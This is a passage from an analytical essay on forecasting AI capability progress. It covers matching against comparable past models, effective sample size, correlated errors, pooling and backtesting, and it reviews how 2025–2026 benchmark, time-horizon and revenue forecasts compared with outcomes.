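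Averaging can cancel out mismatches that point in different directions, but a leading model's mismatches mostly point the same way because nearly all the candidates are weaker than it is. Adding more of them therefore pulls the average further towards what happens to weaker models.

Modern weather forecasters typically use a few tens of analogues. They can do this because they have much more data and reduce the number of features first. Platzer and colleagues' formula implies that if 62 cases provide one match of a given closeness on three features, they provide ten equally close matches on only about 1.3 features. With 20,000 cases, going from one match to ten reduces the number of features from three to 2.3.

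### How many independent cases

A list of five comparables is worth fewer than five if some have much more weight than others. The *effective number of comparables* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average as stable as the weighted one:

effective number = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

The five invented comparables have weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 1. The squares of the weights add up to 0.225, so the effective number of comparables is 1 / 0.225, or about 4.4. If the closest comparable had a weight of 0.8 and the other four had 0.05 each, the effective number would be only about 1.5. Costa applies the same formula to the 16 sources in the audit. METR supplies so many of the results that the 16 are equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources.

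The formula assumes the comparables are independent, but AI models aren't. Developers buy chips from the same few makers, so a better chip can speed up several model lines at once. They read each other's papers and hire each other's researchers. Some also use *distillation*, training one model on another's answers, so the new model's gain partly repeats the older one's.

Two releases from one developer may even share a pretrained model. Kaplan gives nearly equal pretraining losses for GPT-4o and o1, as one would expect if OpenAI had built both on the same pretrained model. If they did share one, treating them as separate tests of pretraining would count the same run twice.

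A common test also makes the measurement errors similar. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 had raised many recent models' horizons together, so averaging over more of those models would not have removed it. For the same reason, Costa warns against treating METR's 52 results as 52 independent replications.

If *n* is the effective number and *ρ* is the average correlation between the comparables' gains, then:

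independent cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

| Correlation | Five comparables, effective number 4.4 | 62 equally weighted models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Even a low correlation of 0.2 reduces 62 models to the equivalent of fewer than five independent cases. Adding more models can never raise that number above 1/*ρ*, which is five at a correlation of 0.2 and two at 0.5. A forecaster could estimate the correlation by checking whether different developers' gains rise and fall in the same years, though the estimate would be rough with only a few years of data.

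Causes that affect all the comparables do little harm to a forecast while they stay the same. If every developer gained from the same new chips last year, and the new model's successors will gain as much from the next ones, the comparables' average already includes the right gain from chips. But if conditions change, forecasts based on the comparables will all be wrong in the same direction.

### What the repairs cost

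Dropping features is the easiest way to get more cases. In Costa's sample, a forecaster who stops requiring a compute estimate can use all 26 models that have a time horizon, instead of only 7. But models that differ in an important way can then look alike.

Another way to use a small library, which Van den Dool suggested, is to build an artificial match from several real ones. Suppose a new model leads its best rival by 6 points, and the only two past model lines led theirs by 2 and 8. Weighting them one-third and two-thirds produces a blend with a lead of 6. If those lines went on to gain 8 and 14 points, the same weights give a forecast gain of 12. Blended weather patterns clearly beat natural matches in at least one use, estimating surface weather in the United States from pressure patterns higher up. For AI models, the method assumes that gains change linearly with the size of the lead,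 and two cases are too few to test that.

Open-weight models are a more promising source of extra cases. Their compute estimates are public, and anyone can test them again when a benchmark changes. Costa recommends keeping a fixed group of them for repeated testing. But METR usually takes one to two weeks per model, so testing all 35 in the audit one after another would take 8 to 16 months. Evaluators also need a provider that runs the models correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks. If open-weight developers learn from closed frontier models, their gains may show how quickly they can catch up rather than how quickly the frontier advances.

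*Checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, add far more rows to a table than independent cases. Costa praises Pythia, a set of research models with many checkpoints and a fixed order of training data, as a way to study how training works. For forecasting, though, a hundred checkpoints from one run, with a correlation of 0.95 between them, provide only as much information as 1.05 independent cases. The checkpoints also show how a model improves within a run, while a milestone forecast depends on how much better the next model will be.

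*Pooling* adds no cases. It pulls the comparables' average towards the trend for all model lines, and pulls harder when the comparables are few:

pooled gain = (*n* × comparables' average + *K* × overall average) / (*n* + *K*)

Here *n* is the number of independent cases, and *K* is the value of *n* at which the two averages deserve equal weight. *K* should be small if groups of similar lines really improve at different rates, and large if most of the differences between groups are due to chance. The formula works like PECOTA's baseline.

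If the comparables gained 2.2 doublings on average, all lines gained 1.7 and *K* is 4, the pooled gain is 1.96 doublings with 4.4 independent cases and 1.84 with 1.6. Pooling protects against a lucky set of matches, but it also lowers the forecast for a line that is truly faster than the rest. After a change of compute regime, the overall average may also be out of date.

The last repair is to state a wider range. The comparables' own spread is too narrow when they share causes, since whatever moved them all together left no differences between them. If *s* is their standard deviation, *n* is again the effective number before any correction for correlation, and the new model's successors will face different shared conditions, then:

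standard deviation of the forecast = *s* × √((1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*) + 1/*n*)

The five comparables' gains have a standard deviation of about 0.74 doublings, after the usual correction for a small sample. With no correlation, the forecast's standard deviation is 0.82. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model's 4-hour horizon has an 80% chance of growing to between 9 and 38 hours in a year. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.33 and the 80% range is 6 to 59 hours, which is too wide to be very useful for planning.

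The wider range also raises the chance of reaching 32 hours within a year from 16% to 27%, because a large gain is now more plausible. It lowers the chance of reaching the easier milestone of 8 hours from 93% to 81%.

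## Does matching beat a simple trend line?

With so few independent cases, matching may well not improve forecasts enough to justify the extra work. PECOTA hardly beat Marcel, which used no comparables, and AI forecasters have two options that are even simpler than Marcel.

One is a trend line. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fit a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' time horizons since 2023, which gives a doubling about every 129 days. The other is to expect next year's gain to equal last year's:

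forecast = present score + (present score − score a year ago)

This "same gain" rule is a comparables forecast with one comparable, the model line's own past year. No other full-year record can be more recent. Adding other model lines brings in older or less similar cases, so it helps only if it reduces random error enough to make up for that.

A comparables method should therefore have to beat both rules in a backtest on accuracy and coverage. Its central forecasts should be closer to the actual results than theirs, and its 80% ranges should contain about 80% of those results. Nobody appears to have published such a test for frontier models.

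### How to run the backtest

For forecasts of the next 12 months, the test would go like this:

1. Choose a cut-off date and gather only the scores, compute estimates and benchmark versions that people could see on that day.
2. Fit the capability scale to those scores. Use the same data to choose the features, their weights and the number of comparables, keeping only comparables with a full year of successors by the cut-off.
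3. Forecast each model line's gain with all three methods, giving a central figure, an 80% range and a probability of reaching the milestone.
4. Move the cut-off forward by a few months and repeat.
5. Compare the three methods on the same model lines and dates.

The simple rules also need ranges that reflect how far off their forecasts could be. Malo and colleagues get theirs by resampling the models 10,000 times and refitting the line each time, which shows how uncertain the line is. But a new model can also land well off the line, so this kind of range will usually be too narrow, which makes the trend line too easy to beat. Basing each rule's range on its own past errors would be fairer.

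Coverage alone can be misleading, because a method can achieve it with very wide ranges. A standard score for 80% ranges penalises both faults, and lower is better:

score = width of the range + 10 × distance of the outcome outside it

The 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. Suppose a model line gains 2.8 doublings. A range of 1.2 to 3.2 contains the outcome, so it scores its width, 2.0. A range of 1.4 to 2.0 is only 0.6 wide, but it misses by 0.8 and scores 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.6.

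The test also needs enough cases to tell a real fault from bad luck. PECOTA's 80% ranges contained only 63.5% of hitters' seasons, and detecting a fault of about that size would take roughly 28 independent forecasts. The four separate years since 2022 are too few unless different developers' gains are close to independent, which they probably aren't. Six-month forecasts would double the number of periods to eight.

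### How later knowledge leaks in

Limiting a backtest to what people knew at the time is hard because evaluators revise old results. A backtest with a December 2025 cut-off that used METR's January 2026 revision would give a trend of 2.8 doublings a year, but a forecaster at the time would have seen 2.2. The forecaster also has to score the result on the old version or link the two versions.

Capability indexes can also leak later information into earlier forecasts, because new scores can change the estimates for old models. Refitting the index at every cut-off fixes this, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that results from fits to different amounts of data are hard to compare. One solution is to convert each forecast back into a predicted score on a named benchmark before checking it.

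Hindsight can also affect the choice of cases and features. Starting from today's list of leading developers leaves out those that fell behind. If a test simulates forecasting in mid-2024, separating reasoning models from the rest relies on a distinction that few forecasters would have made then.

Even the cut-off date can decide the result of a comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend from the start of September 2024 and slightly underestimated progress over the next year. The paper deliberately chose that date as the worst case, because it fell just before reasoning models arrived. This is a useful stress test, but a fair comparison needs many cut-off dates.

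### The closest published tests

Pimpale and colleagues ran a contest of this kind in early 2025, though none of their six methods uses comparables. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of capability and then turn it into a score:

capability = *c* × input + *d*

score = σ(*e* × capability + *f*)

The input is again compute or release date. The researchers tried two measures of capability. *Elo* is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. *PC-1* is the main factor behind a model's benchmark scores.

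They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the errors in percentage points, counting only models at the frontier.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
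|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both start from the release date. This makes sense if, as the researchers suspect, the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But relying on the date is awkward when forecasting from comparable past models, because all of them were released before the new one.

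The results are noisy because some test periods lasted only two months and contained few frontier models. The contest also measured error rather than coverage, and it did not include a same-gain rule.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested coverage using thousands of open-weight models. They estimated the score that 98% of models should fall below for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the limit was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On hard maths problems, too many new models scored above the limit, at least in the earliest test.

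A difference of two percentage points matters here because only 2% of models should exceed the limit. If 4% do, that is twice as many as forecast.

One of the methods, which is close to matching, sorts models into groups with similar compute and sets a single limit for each group. Its average coverage error on later models was 2.8 points, compared with 2.2 for a smooth curve and 3.6 for a limit that ignores compute. On a separate measure of accuracy, the groups fitted the earlier models slightly better than the curve did but predicted the later ones slightly worse. Grouping models by compute was clearly better than ignoring compute, but the smooth curve predicted later models at least as well as the groups did.

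Epoch AI's later contest between eight kinds of curve also included no comparables.

### What happened in 2025

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast benchmark scores for January 2026, predicting Elo from release date and then scores from Elo. Epoch AI has since reported results on several of the same benchmarks in its analysis of a survey by the website AI Digest. The survey drew 421 forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3, and a score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

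| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

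The statistical method and the survey were both 6 or 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. A forecast of no progress on SWE-bench Verified would have missed by 9 points, so neither was much of an improvement there.

RE-Bench separates them. The survey was almost exactly right, while the statistical forecast was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be, because it assumed little effort to get the best out of each model and left out the gains from longer reasoning. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The score arrived about a year before their central date, and inside a range so wide that it would have been hard to miss. (The final figure is for Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks.)

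Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some hadn't extrapolated from past scores and had mainly argued that the benchmark was hard. Using a trend line would at least have made them start from those scores.

The survey did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, which is the top of the range of growth rates many forecasters used, gives only $19.2 billion.

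### Too fast and too slow

Forecasters who expected very rapid progress sometimes overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own research within about two years. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Among the worst misses was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

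The overall figure depends on how the group averages. The 15 predictions it scored had a mean pace of 75%, but seven of them were about compute. Averaging by category instead gave 58% to 66%. Time horizons had moved at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the original graph, which contained an error. A backtest needs a frozen copy of each forecast to avoid disputes over which version to score.

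In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Progress may well have sped up, but they had also dropped old predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Leaving out SWE-bench Verified would raise the average even if progress had not sped up.

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitics, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred. Most people on one forecasting panel expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached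 that length in April.

Three results fell inside the intervals stated in Todd's own formal forecasts, and two were far above them. Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

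Time horizons show how much the choice of trend matters. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's version 1.1. Extending it by a year with figures available in early 2026 gives very different answers:

| Rule | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Trend since 2023, doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
| Same pace as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 50 hours |

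METR's November 2026 tasks put recent models at about 40 hours, or one working week. This case shows that trend lines also have a reference class problem. It doesn't show which rule is best, because the tasks have changed and this is a single case worked out with the answer known.

If the old and new tasks are roughly comparable, Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was too low. By March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours by the end of the year, which may prove too high.

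### FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index

FrontierMath was one of Todd's two misses. After joining the panel in August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose almost as sharply. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

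To test roughly whether past gains on other benchmarks could have warned a forecaster, we can treat each benchmark's rise during 2025 as a past case, measure it as a change in the odds of success, and apply that change to FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index. FrontierMath starts from 40.7% at the end of 2025, and the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% in October.

| Past case, during 2025 | Odds multiplied by | FrontierMath a year later | Remote Labor Index a year later |
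|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 72% to 81% | 1.7 | 53% | 4% |
| FrontierMath after o3, 24% to 41% | 2.2 | 60% | 5% |
| OSWorld, 24.5% to 73% | 8.2 | 85% | 17% |
| Cybench, 35% to 82% | 8.5 | 85% | 18% |
| FrontierMath before o3, 2% to 41% | 34 | 96% | 46% |
| What happened | | 94% by September | 41.3% after 13 months |

This is arithmetic done after the fact, and it isn't a backtest. A forecaster in October 2025 would also have had only ten months of these gains. Still, most of the past cases suggest that a score of 41% could double within a year, which is far from Todd's 32%. (Todd made that forecast earlier and with less data.)

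The two FrontierMath rows cover nearly the same year and differ only in whether it starts just before or just after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The same-gain rule can use either row to forecast FrontierMath itself, and moving the start by a few weeks changes its forecast from 60% to 96%.

Matching on the starting score would have worked fairly well. Among the cases from other benchmarks, Cybench started closest to FrontierMath's 41% and gives a forecast of 85%. FrontierMath before o3 started closest to the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% and gives a forecast of 46%. But a forecaster could as reasonably have matched on the type of work. OSWorld also tests whether AI can use a computer to do practical tasks, and it gives a forecast of only 17% for the index. With five overlapping rows from four benchmarks, a forecaster can't tell which kind of similarity makes forecasts more accurate.

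A single release also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's results. For those models, the 17% and 18% from OSWorld and Cybench would have been good forecasts. The index also gives reason not to assume that AI will improve slowly at work a program can't easily check.

In October 2025, the Remote Labor Index had no earlier scores to which a forecaster could apply a trend line or a same-gain rule, so any forecast had to use results from other benchmarks. Forecasting scores on new benchmarks may therefore be one of the better uses of matching, though the forecasts here range from 4% to 46%.

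### Where matching could still help

Matching might also improve a forecast's range without improving its central estimate. A trend line's past errors show how far the frontier has departed from the trend, but there is only one frontier. The records of individual model lines show how often progress has stalled, jumped or doubled in pace. The interval score would test whether this extra information improves the ranges. The ranges would still be too narrow after a change that affects every developer at once.

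Matching might also help predict which developer will reach a milestone first, which a frontier trend can't do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the ten best models are within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress, so it would be hard to separate them by matching on overall capability. Their strengths differ more. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing comparables with a similar profile of strengths could capture these differences. A simpler method would add each developer's usual advantage or disadvantage to the common trend, and matching should have to beat that as well.

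The case for matching is strongest for models behind the frontier. In a separate test of their 38 models, Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores for all the models in each test group, not only the leaders. Predictions from release date alone had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute and 6.8 for PC-1. Release date is a good guide to the best model available but a much weaker guide to the others, since strong and weak models come out in the same month.

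A simple rule is to assume that Chinese models follow the frontier with a fixed delay. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate that the best Chinese models are about four months behind on Epoch AI's capability index. They note that this would imply a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview by August 2026, though they doubted that one existed. If the delay varies with the developer or the task, comparable past models might predict it better than a single average.

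Open-weight models are also the most practical place to try the full backtest, because their data is public. Zhang and colleagues' data includes thousands of models, but many are versions of the same base model, so it provides far fewer independent cases. Success on open-weight models also would not guarantee success at the frontier. Zhang and colleagues tested their limits only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, and a forecast of the next record-setting model will often have to go beyond that range.
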